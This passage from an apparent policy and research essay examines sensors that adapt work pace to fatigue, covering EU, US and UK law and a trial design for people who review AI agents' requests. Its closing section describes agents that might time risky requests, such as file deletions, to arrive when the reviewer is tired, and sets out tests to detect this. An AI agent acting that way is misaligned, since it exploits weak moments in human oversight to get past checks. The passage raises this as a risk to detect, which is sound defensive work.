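Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and several were far behind. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, described progress across the EU in August as slow, and expected the main Czech provisions to apply from 1 January 2027. According to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), the upper house of the German parliament passed a resolution on 25 September asking for a bill, and the government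 had still published no draft by 28 September. The law firm CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reported that Hungary had taken no steps at all. Until a state acts, a courier there generally can't enforce the Directive against a private platform.

Even full transposition would leave out most people who work to a machine's pace. Eurofound reports that Germany does not currently plan to extend the rules beyond platform work, so they would not cover ordinary warehouse employees.

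### The United States and Britain

Congress has passed no general privacy law, so American workers rely on narrower federal rules and state laws. The Americans with Disabilities Act allows an employer to require employees to have a medical examination only if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Monitoring workers' hearts for signs of stress might count as such an examination, but using software to count their open requests almost certainly would not. The Act also allows voluntary medical examinations within employee health programs, which again raises the question of what counts as voluntary at work.

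Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get a written release before collecting fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of the face, hand or eye. But employers can make signing the release a condition of employment, the kind of pressure that makes consent suspect under the GDPR. The Act also doesn't list heartbeat or EEG data. California's privacy law, which has fully covered employees of larger businesses since 2023, lets workers ask what data an employer holds about them and limit some uses of sensitive data. Since 2025, sensitive data has included data from the nervous system, such as EEG.

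Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU but has no equivalent of the EU's ban on inferring emotions. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, also regards consent as rarely suitable at work. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure and related organizations to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centers. ID cards would have been enough, but the employer had offered no clear alternative to the scans, and the regulator thought employees were unlikely to feel able to refuse.

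### Speeding up when workers have slack

So far the law mostly concerns what an employer may detect, but what the system does with the result matters at least as much. Designers usually aim for an ideal level of load, so most adaptive systems can add work as well as remove it, as Freeman's brain-wave loop and PRO-MIND do.

Suppose software aims to keep the reviewer busy exactly 90 per cent of the time. When she is tired and needs 2.1 minutes a review, her agents send about 26 requests an hour instead of 30, which helps her. When she is fresh and needs 1.5 minutes, they send 36, and her free time drops from 15 minutes an hour to six. Over four fresh hours and four tired ones, she completes about 247 requests, compared with 223 if the software could only slow the agents down. The extra 24 take 36 minutes of her free time. The calculation assumes that the busier morning doesn't tire her sooner.

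An employer can get the same result from software that only slows the work. If the agents send 40 requests an hour by default, even a fresh reviewer is at her limit, so the software slows them to 36 an hour all morning. She again has six minutes an hour to herself, although the software seems only to have eased her work. A rule that the system may only slow the work therefore protects workers only if the starting rate is also agreed.

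There are legitimate reasons to add work. A control-room operator with an empty screen at four in the morning may need something to do, and some pickers like a fast pace. But the system can offer extra work and let the worker choose whether to accept it, without using a sensor to estimate her spare capacity. In the EU, the AI Act's ban would also cover office software that measured boredom from biometric data to fill a quiet hour.

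### When the same signal feeds pay and discipline

In France, Amazon used the same scanner records to find workers who needed help, move people between tasks, plan shifts, decide on training and appraise each worker weekly. Finding workers who need help is close to what supporters of adaptive systems want. But a picker who knows that the same records are used to appraise her has good reason to hide that she is struggling, and the tricks that Amazon workers use in the United States show how she could do it.

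Route data can serve the same two purposes. In a survey by UNI Global Union, an international federation of unions, a French delivery driver said that the contractor running the deliveries could see the whole route and how long each stop took. The contractor used this to redirect drivers who had finished early and to warn drivers about breaks it considered excessive. This is one driver's account, but the same software can be used for both without any changes.

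The GDPR restricts such reuse by requiring companies to collect data for specified purposes and not process them in ways incompatible with those purposes. But an employer can name several purposes from the start, as Amazon did. In the French case, the court asked whether each purpose required keeping the data for 31 days, and did not object to combining the purposes.

A record of fatigue would create risks beyond discipline. It would show which workers tire soonest, and these may include older workers, pregnant women and people with chronic illnesses. A manager could then give them fewer shifts without mentioning the readings, and a worker who suspected this would struggle to prove it.

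### Drowsiness warnings in cars

Supporters of sensing can reply that none of this follows from the sensor itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires new cars, vans, trucks and buses to have a system that warns drowsy drivers. The system may keep only the data it needs, within a closed loop inside the vehicle, and must delete them immediately after processing. No third party may ever have access to the data.

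The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets the technical requirements and test procedures for systems that warn drowsy drivers. Such a system has to work without biometric information about anyone in the vehicle, including facial recognition. It can judge alertness from how the person drives, for instance from small steering corrections. A second system, which warns distracted drivers, may use a camera but must not identify the person, and its data must stay within the same kind of closed loop. The Commission accepts similar reasoning in the workplace. A call center may use emotion recognition to train its staff if the results never reach the people who make personnel decisions and cannot affect the employee's assessment or promotion.

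These rules show that lawmakers can require systems that protect drivers without reporting on them, and that manufacturers can build such systems. The rules alone don't establish how many accidents the warnings prevent. Private motorists are also an easier case, because the carmaker doesn't set their wages. Employers often own the vehicles their employees drive, and may want to know more about the drivers.

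According to *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, a report from the British transport research company TRL, truck fleets commonly install extra monitoring systems after buying the vehicles. These systems often do more than warn the driver, and some send alerts to fleet managers after someone has checked each alert against the data.

The fleets are right that sensors make mistakes and that nobody can check a particular alarm in a closed loop. A manager may also need to know that the driver of a 40-tonne truck is falling asleep, since other people could die. But the vehicle can keep warning the driver to stop, and testing before sale can show how often the alarms are wrong. Danger to others might justify telling a manager when a driver ignores an alert, but not storing every yawn. This reasoning hardly applies to pickers or reviewers, whose fatigue rarely endangers anyone else within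 seconds.

### Conditions for sensing at work

If an employer does use sensors to set the pace, the car rules suggest processing the readings on the device and deleting them at once. This is technically simple, since PRO-MIND's main calculation compares average times between heartbeats, which a watch could do. The device would still need to keep a baseline for each worker, which she should be able to erase when she leaves or changes jobs.

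Only a command to change the pace should leave the device, but even that command is a health reading with fewer details. If a picker's headset drops from ninety items an hour to sixty whenever her watch detects fatigue, anyone who reads the log of picked items can tell when she was tired. This weakens the comparison with cars, where nothing has to leave the device.

One remedy is for the log to record that the headset slowed down but not whether the cause was the sensor, the picker turning a dial or a scheduled easy period. The more often the dial or the schedule slows the headset, the less supervisors can infer about the picker from a slow hour. As with a pause button, her quota would also have to fall, or the sensor would only move her overload to another part of the day. Supervisors could still plan the work from weekly totals for the whole team.

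Workers who refuse the sensors must not be worse off for it, which takes more than a promise not to punish them. Suppose the sensors give workers an average of 90 minutes of slower work a shift. Those who refuse would lose this relief unless they got the same 90 minutes at fixed times. Refusing would also reveal less about a worker if everyone were offered both arrangements and could switch without giving a reason. As in the film crew example, the person who says no would get an equally good place to work.

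An individual worker's refusal doesn't change the starting rate or the quota, so employers also need an agreement with workers' representatives. The Commission notes that EU employment law requires employers to consult workers or their representatives about such technology, and that collective agreements may be more protective than the AI Act. German works councils have a stronger right, because an employer needs their agreement, or a ruling by a conciliation board, to introduce equipment that can monitor workers' behavior or performance. A union can demand to see how the software works and threaten to withhold its agreement, while a new picker is unlikely to do either.

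But an agreement can't replace each worker's right to refuse, because most of the workforce might accept a heart sensor that gives wrong readings for a colleague on beta blockers. An agreement also can't override the GDPR, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that agreements about employees' data must meet the regulation's general requirements.

The last condition is a ban on using the data for anything else, including pay, appraisal, discipline, dismissal, hiring and training the employer's other software. The ban should explicitly cover fatigue, where the AI Act leaves a gap, and the record of pace commands as well as the readings. Deleting the data does more to enforce the ban than any policy, because managers can't misuse deleted records.

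Deleting the data can hurt workers, though. A picker who injures her back might want to show that the headset kept her at ninety items an hour on days when her watch readings indicated exhaustion. Warehouse quota laws in several American states let workers request their speed data for this kind of dispute. She could keep a private copy of her readings on her phone, but a manager who doubted that she was tired could then ask to see it, so the agreement would have to forbid managers from asking.

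## How an adaptive agent could be tested

An employer who accepted all of these conditions would still not know whether the sensing helps. Only 11 of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed observed people beyond a single session. Researchers usually measure the accuracy of the sensing or the quality of one decision, and almost never whether the whole loop of sensing and adapting improves the work over time. A more useful trial would run for weeks in a real job, with comparison groups that separate the effect of sensing from the effect of having less to do. People who review the work of software agents would suit such a trial, because the software already determines when requests arrive and records every answer.

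### Five ways to set the pace

Suppose a company employs several hundred reviewers, each with three agents that together send thirty requests an hour. The trial lasts six weeks. In the first week everyone works at the usual pace, while the adaptive software runs in the background and records when it would have slowed the agents. A computer then randomly assigns each reviewer to one of five groups, or arms. Reviewers settle in during the second week, and the results come from the remaining four weeks, or 20 shifts.

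| Arm | How requests arrive | What it would mean if the adaptive arm did better |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pace | Thirty an hour all day | The system improves on current practice, for whatever reason |
| Adaptive | One agent pauses when the software judges the reviewer overloaded or tired | |
| Yoked control | One agent pauses whenever it did for somebody in the adaptive arm on the previous shift | Matching the pauses to the reviewer's own state helps |
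| Worker-set | The reviewer pauses agents when she likes | The software chooses the moments better, or spares her the effort of choosing |
| Capped | The same lower limit all day | Sensing achieves more than a simple rule |

The researchers use the first week to help choose the cap. If the software would have paused an agent for 90 minutes of an average eight-hour shift, reviewers in the adaptive arm will get about 225 requests a shift instead of 240. A cap of 28 an hour gives almost the same total, so any difference between the arms comes from timing. A cap of 24 might protect people better, but it would cut the total to 192, and reviewers might then catch more errors only because they had fewer requests to read.

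The yoked arm may do well because most people tire at similar times, such as late in the afternoon, so a pause meant for one reviewer will often suit another. If it does as well as the adaptive arm, and both do better than the capped arm, the company could pause agents by timetable and do without the sensors. Reviewers in the yoked and adaptive arms should see the same icon when an agent pauses, and nobody should tell them which arm they are in.

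Earlier experiments have used parts of this design. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) cites an experiment that compared adaptive help with permanent help and with no help. In *Your Eyes Controlled the Game* (2025), people trained in virtual reality while either they or a program adjusted the difficulty, and workload ratings did not differ significantly between these conditions.

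Participants in all five arms would wear the same watch, so that wearing it can't explain a difference between the arms. In the EU, the software would have to estimate fatigue rather than stress to comply with the AI Act.

### Planting errors

The main outcome is the share of planted errors that each reviewer catches. Researchers put requests with a known error into her queue, and the software blocks any she approves before they do damage. Real errors aren't enough to measure this share, because nobody knows how many she has missed.

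Airports already test their staff this way by projecting stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto the images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) studied an airport where staff caught 88 per cent of these images. But when 51 screeners rated a sample, they found 34 per cent unrealistic in some way. Screeners mentioned guns lying on top of small purses, where no terrorist would hide one. A reviewer who learned to spot the test requests could likewise score well without reading the real ones any more carefully.

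The planted faults also have to be ones that no warning reveals. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily noticed faulty work when it failed a visible check, but often missed it, while feeling highly confident, when it passed the checks. That confidence is also a reason not to rely on reviewers' own opinion of how well they are checking.

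*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when 2 per cent of images contain one than when half do, so planting many faults would make reviewers more alert than usual. But the scores become unreliable if there are too few. At a rate of 2 per cent, a reviewer sees about five planted faults a shift, or 100 over the trial. If she catches half of them on average, chance alone moves her score by about 5 percentage points either way. With one fault a shift, it would move her score by about 11 points.

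Reviewers can also catch more faults by rejecting more requests. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organization whose automatic checker has failed. If its staff wrongly reject 5 per cent of sound work, it detects 21.5 per cent of errors. If staff with the same level of skill wrongly reject 20 per cent, it detects 50.6 per cent. The trial therefore has to record how many sound requests each reviewer turns down.

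Planted faults test only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Following real requests after approval would partly remedy this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record which AI-generated work a person reviewed, what defects it turned out to have, how severe they were and when somebody found them.

### Output, strain and the next morning

The researchers should measure output per shift as well as faults caught, because a reviewer who handles only ten requests a day may catch every fault. They should count finished requests in the software's log rather than ask people how long they worked. In a study by METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI, some developers found it difficult to time their own tasks because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

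Reviewers would fill in NASA-TLX at the end of one shift a week, because they can make few errors even when their workload is heavy. They would also rate their tiredness, which NASA-TLX leaves out, from 0 to 10 at the end of each shift and again the next morning. A reviewer who rates her tiredness 7 after a shift and 5 the next morning hasn't fully recovered. An adaptive system could make each afternoon easier and still leave people more tired by Friday, for instance if they skipped their breaks because the work felt manageable, so the log should also record breaks.

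The last outcome is how many people refuse the sensors, at the start or later. If reviewers who wear the watch catch 10 percentage points more faults, but four in ten refuse to wear it and gain nothing, the average gain across the workforce is only 6 points.

### What would count against adaptation

With this many outcomes and arms, one comparison will probably favor the adaptive system by chance, so the researchers should publish which results they would treat as a failure before the trial starts. Suppose the share of faults caught has a standard deviation of 20 points across reviewers, and the company decides that a gain of less than 6 points isn't worth the cost and intrusion of sensors.

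The adaptive agent would fail most clearly if the confidence interval for its gain over the yoked arm lay entirely below 6 points. Reading each reviewer's state would then add too little to be useful, however much better the adaptive arm did than the fixed-pace arm. The company should also drop the sensors if the gain over the capped arm is that small. The agent would also fail if it produced a worthwhile gain in faults caught but clearly worse recovery by the next morning, because the improvement would come with harm to reviewers' health.

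A statistically non-significant difference would not by itself rule out a worthwhile gain. If a trial with 64 people in each arm found no difference, the 95 per cent confidence interval would still run from about −7 to +7 points, which includes such a gain. With 175 in each arm, the interval would run from about −4 to +4 and would rule it out.

### How many people it takes

The usual standard is an 80 per cent chance, called the power of the trial, of detecting a real difference while accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) give the formula in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*. The number of people needed in each arm is

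*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*², or about 15.7 ÷ *d*²,

where *d* is the difference to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people.

| Difference to detect | In faults caught | People per arm | Five arms | People per arm, allowing for three main comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
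| 0.5 standard deviations | 10 points | 64 | 320 | 84 |
| 0.3 standard deviations | 6 points | 175 | 875 | 233 |

An experiment with 12 people in each arm, like the one by Prinzel and colleagues, is likely to detect only differences above roughly 1.1 standard deviations. That would be 22 points here, far more than anyone should expect from pausing an agent for 90 minutes a day. In medical education, Naqvi and colleagues report that two active teaching methods often differ by only 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations. The adaptive and yoked arms are similarly close, since both provide the same amount of relief. If the true difference is 0.3 standard deviations and the researchers recruit only enough people to detect a difference of 0.5, their chance of finding it is only about 40 per cent.

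The last column is for a trial that compares the adaptive arm with each of the yoked, worker-set and capped arms. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, the researchers test each comparison at a third of that level, which replaces 1.96 with 2.39. If one reviewer in five drops out, the company has to recruit 219 people to finish with 175. If it assigns whole teams of ten to the same arm, to stop colleagues with different rules from swapping work, it needs about 254 people instead of 175, assuming that a twentieth of the variation in scores lies between teams.

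The researchers could recruit fewer people by having each reviewer work under two arrangements in turn. If reviewers' scores in the two periods correlate at 0.7, about 55 people are enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, compared with 350 split into two separate groups. But a reviewer who got used to skimming at thirty requests an hour might keep skimming after the pace dropped, and the comparison would then understate the benefit of the slower pace.

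A small pilot can show whether the watches work and how much scores vary, but not how large the effect will be. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019) illustrates this with vocabulary studies. Older people know more words than younger people overall, but studies of about 20 people found anything from a strong advantage for the young to an even stronger one for the old. Published effect sizes are also a poor guide, because journals favor significant findings, and in a small study only a large effect is significant.

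### People who refuse the trial

METR's two trials of AI coding tools show how volunteers can distort a result. In the first, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each one. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for that reason, and one developer finished none of their no-AI tasks. METR concluded that the second trial probably underestimated how much AI speeds people up.

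Reviewers don't choose their requests, so they can't hold any back, but they can leave. Suppose a fifth of the people in the fixed-pace arm quit because they are exhausted. Those people would have caught 30 per cent of the faults, and the others catch 55 per cent. The arm's score is then 55 per cent if researchers count only the people who stayed, but 50 per cent if they count everyone who started. Leaving out the people who quit would make an exhausting pace look better than it was. Researchers should therefore keep scoring people who switch to another pace, and count them in the arm they were originally assigned to.

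### A person behind the curtain

Before paying for sensors, a company could have a person play the adaptive system, a method designers call the Wizard of Oz. A trained observer watches a reviewer's screen, and perhaps her face through a camera, and pauses an agent when the reviewer seems to be struggling. The reviewer believes software is pausing the agent.

Having a person choose when to offer relief tests whether good timing helps before anyone builds a detector. If even an attentive observer can't choose useful moments, a program that reads a pulse probably can't either, although it might detect a change that no observer could see. If the observer succeeds, the company learns only that good timing helps, not that a machine can match it. The method is expensive because each observer can follow only a few reviewers, and observers also get tired.

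### A coin flip at every alarm

Health researchers developed the micro-randomized trial to test prompts one at a time, a method that Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*. In one such trial, HeartSteps, a phone app chose at random whether to suggest some exercise, five times a day for 42 days, with a 60 per cent chance each time that it would. After each choice, a wristband counted the person's steps for 30 minutes.

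Whenever the reviewers' software detected overload, it could flip a virtual coin and pause an agent only if the coin came up heads. With four alarms a shift, each reviewer would have 80 coin flips in four weeks. The software could also pause agents at random moments without an alarm. If those pauses helped reviewers just as much, the alarms would be adding no benefit.

Such a trial needs fewer people because it compares each reviewer with herself, but it measures only immediate effects. A pause at ten o'clock may leave her fresher at noon, and if the next coin flip then gives her no help, her better work is counted as work done without help. Planted faults are also too rare for such a short window. Half an hour at the full pace contains 0.3 of them on average, and fifty reviewers together would see only about a thousand in the half-hours after their alarms. The trial also can't show whether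 four weeks with the system are better than four weeks with a cap.

For questions about a whole strategy, Qian and colleagues recommend assigning people once, at the start. The two methods can be combined. BariFit, a 120-day trial for people who had had weight-loss surgery, assigned each person one way of setting step goals for the whole trial but randomized the text messages every day. Similarly, the company could keep its five arms and randomize repeatedly only within the adaptive one.

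### Simulated reviewers

Developers often test agents on language models that play the user, which costs little and harms nobody. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such models with 451 people playing the customers in a standard test of customer-service agents. The models were too cooperative and showed too little frustration, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with the people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the same agent's success rate could vary by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

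Models can forecast some of a person's workload. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) compared NASA-TLX workload ratings from 162 people who did online tasks with ratings from a language model that did the same tasks in the role of a person. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.83 in the task that involved talking to a chatbot. But the model underestimated people's workload in both of the mainly text-based tasks, which are the closest to reviewing. It also disagreed with people about which of two kinds of difficulty was worse.

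None of these simulations covers a six-week job. A simulated reviewer gets tired only in the way its programmer specified, as in Turan's model. It may also fail to adapt to the system, whereas a real reviewer soon learns what makes the agents pause. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) partly addressed this in *NestRL* by training an agent on simulated partners that adjust to it. The agent then also worked better with 25 real people in a cooking game. Simulated reviewers can show what the software does when a queue overflows, but their scores shouldn't be used to decide whether it helps.

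### One site at a time

A large employer may prefer to introduce the system gradually in a stepped-wedge trial, where sites switch over in random order until all have it. Hemming and Taljaard (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, warn that results from before the switch come from systematically earlier dates than results from after it, so anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of the system.

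Suppose six sites take part for seven months, and one site switches to the system at the start of each month from the second onwards. The system has no effect, but the agents' requests become easier to read, and reviewers at every site catch 2 percentage points more faults each month. A simple comparison of all the months with and without the system would show a gain of more than 5 points. Statisticians can adjust for such a trend, but they usually have to assume that it is the same at every site, which is difficult to check with only six sites. People at sites still waiting to switch may also start copying the new practice early.

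Where possible, Hemming and Taljaard prefer to assign half the sites to the new system and half to the old one at the same time. Sites reluctant to go without the new system can have it afterwards if it works. A gradual introduction is still much better than introducing the system everywhere at once and comparing the results with last year's.

### Protecting the participants

Some studies deliberately overload people. In the pilot study for *SAHRTA* (2020), a system that adapts how robots work with a human supervisor, participants went through seven periods of seven and a half minutes, three of which were meant to overload them. Volunteers can reasonably agree to that for an hour in a laboratory, but it would be wrong to do it to employees for a month. So the fixed pace should be one the company could justify even if it were not running a trial, and no group should be given a faster one.

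The trial also needs stopping rules. For example, the software could pause an agent immediately if a reviewer in any arm has more than twenty requests waiting, or rates her tiredness at 8 or above two mornings in a row. An independent committee should look at the results halfway through and end any arm that is clearly doing harm.

Anyone should be able to leave the trial or take off the watch without giving a reason, losing pay or having to work faster than the cap. Managers shouldn't learn who has left. The researchers should also tell reviewers beforehand that some requests will be tests, but not which ones. At many airports, screeners who catch too few of the projected threats must retrain before returning to work. In the trial, individual scores should never reach the employer, or reviewers will treat the planted faults as an examination and hide their tiredness. If a person secretly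 plays the system, the researchers need to tell reviewers in advance that they are withholding some details, and explain fully afterwards.

### Checking the agent itself

Engineers should try to break the system before anyone relies on it. They can take off the watch, freeze its last reading or feed the software another person's pulse. They should prepare for faults besides a missing signal, as Goonetilleke and Khalid's faulty glasses showed. When a reading disappears or stops varying, the software should fall back to the capped pace, not the fastest one, and notify the reviewer.

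A second test would check whether people can manipulate the signal. The company could pay ten volunteers to get as many pauses as possible for a day, perhaps by climbing stairs or shaking the watch, and pay another ten to look fresh while working late. Extra pauses would reduce output somewhat, but a daily limit on pauses would contain the loss. Hidden fatigue is more serious, because the software would keep sending requests to someone who can no longer check them. The limits on hours and requests therefore have to apply regardless of the watch's readings.

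The timing of the agents' requests also needs checking, since they may gain from asking when the reviewer is tired. Suppose they send 12 high-risk requests a shift, or 240 over the four weeks. If these were spread evenly, about 60 would arrive in the last two hours of the eight-hour shifts, and chance would rarely push the number above 75. A count of 90 would need an explanation, though it could be an innocent one, because agents often delete files or publish results at the end of a job.

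Engineers can test whether agents time risky requests to a reviewer's fatigue by giving them the same jobs twice in a test environment, once with signs that the reviewer has just started and once with signs that she is exhausted, such as a long history of quick approvals. If the risky requests consistently arrive later or in larger bunches in the second run across repeated tests, the agents are responding to her condition. The software should also record when each request was ready and when it reached her, so that engineers can spot delays they didn't think to test for.
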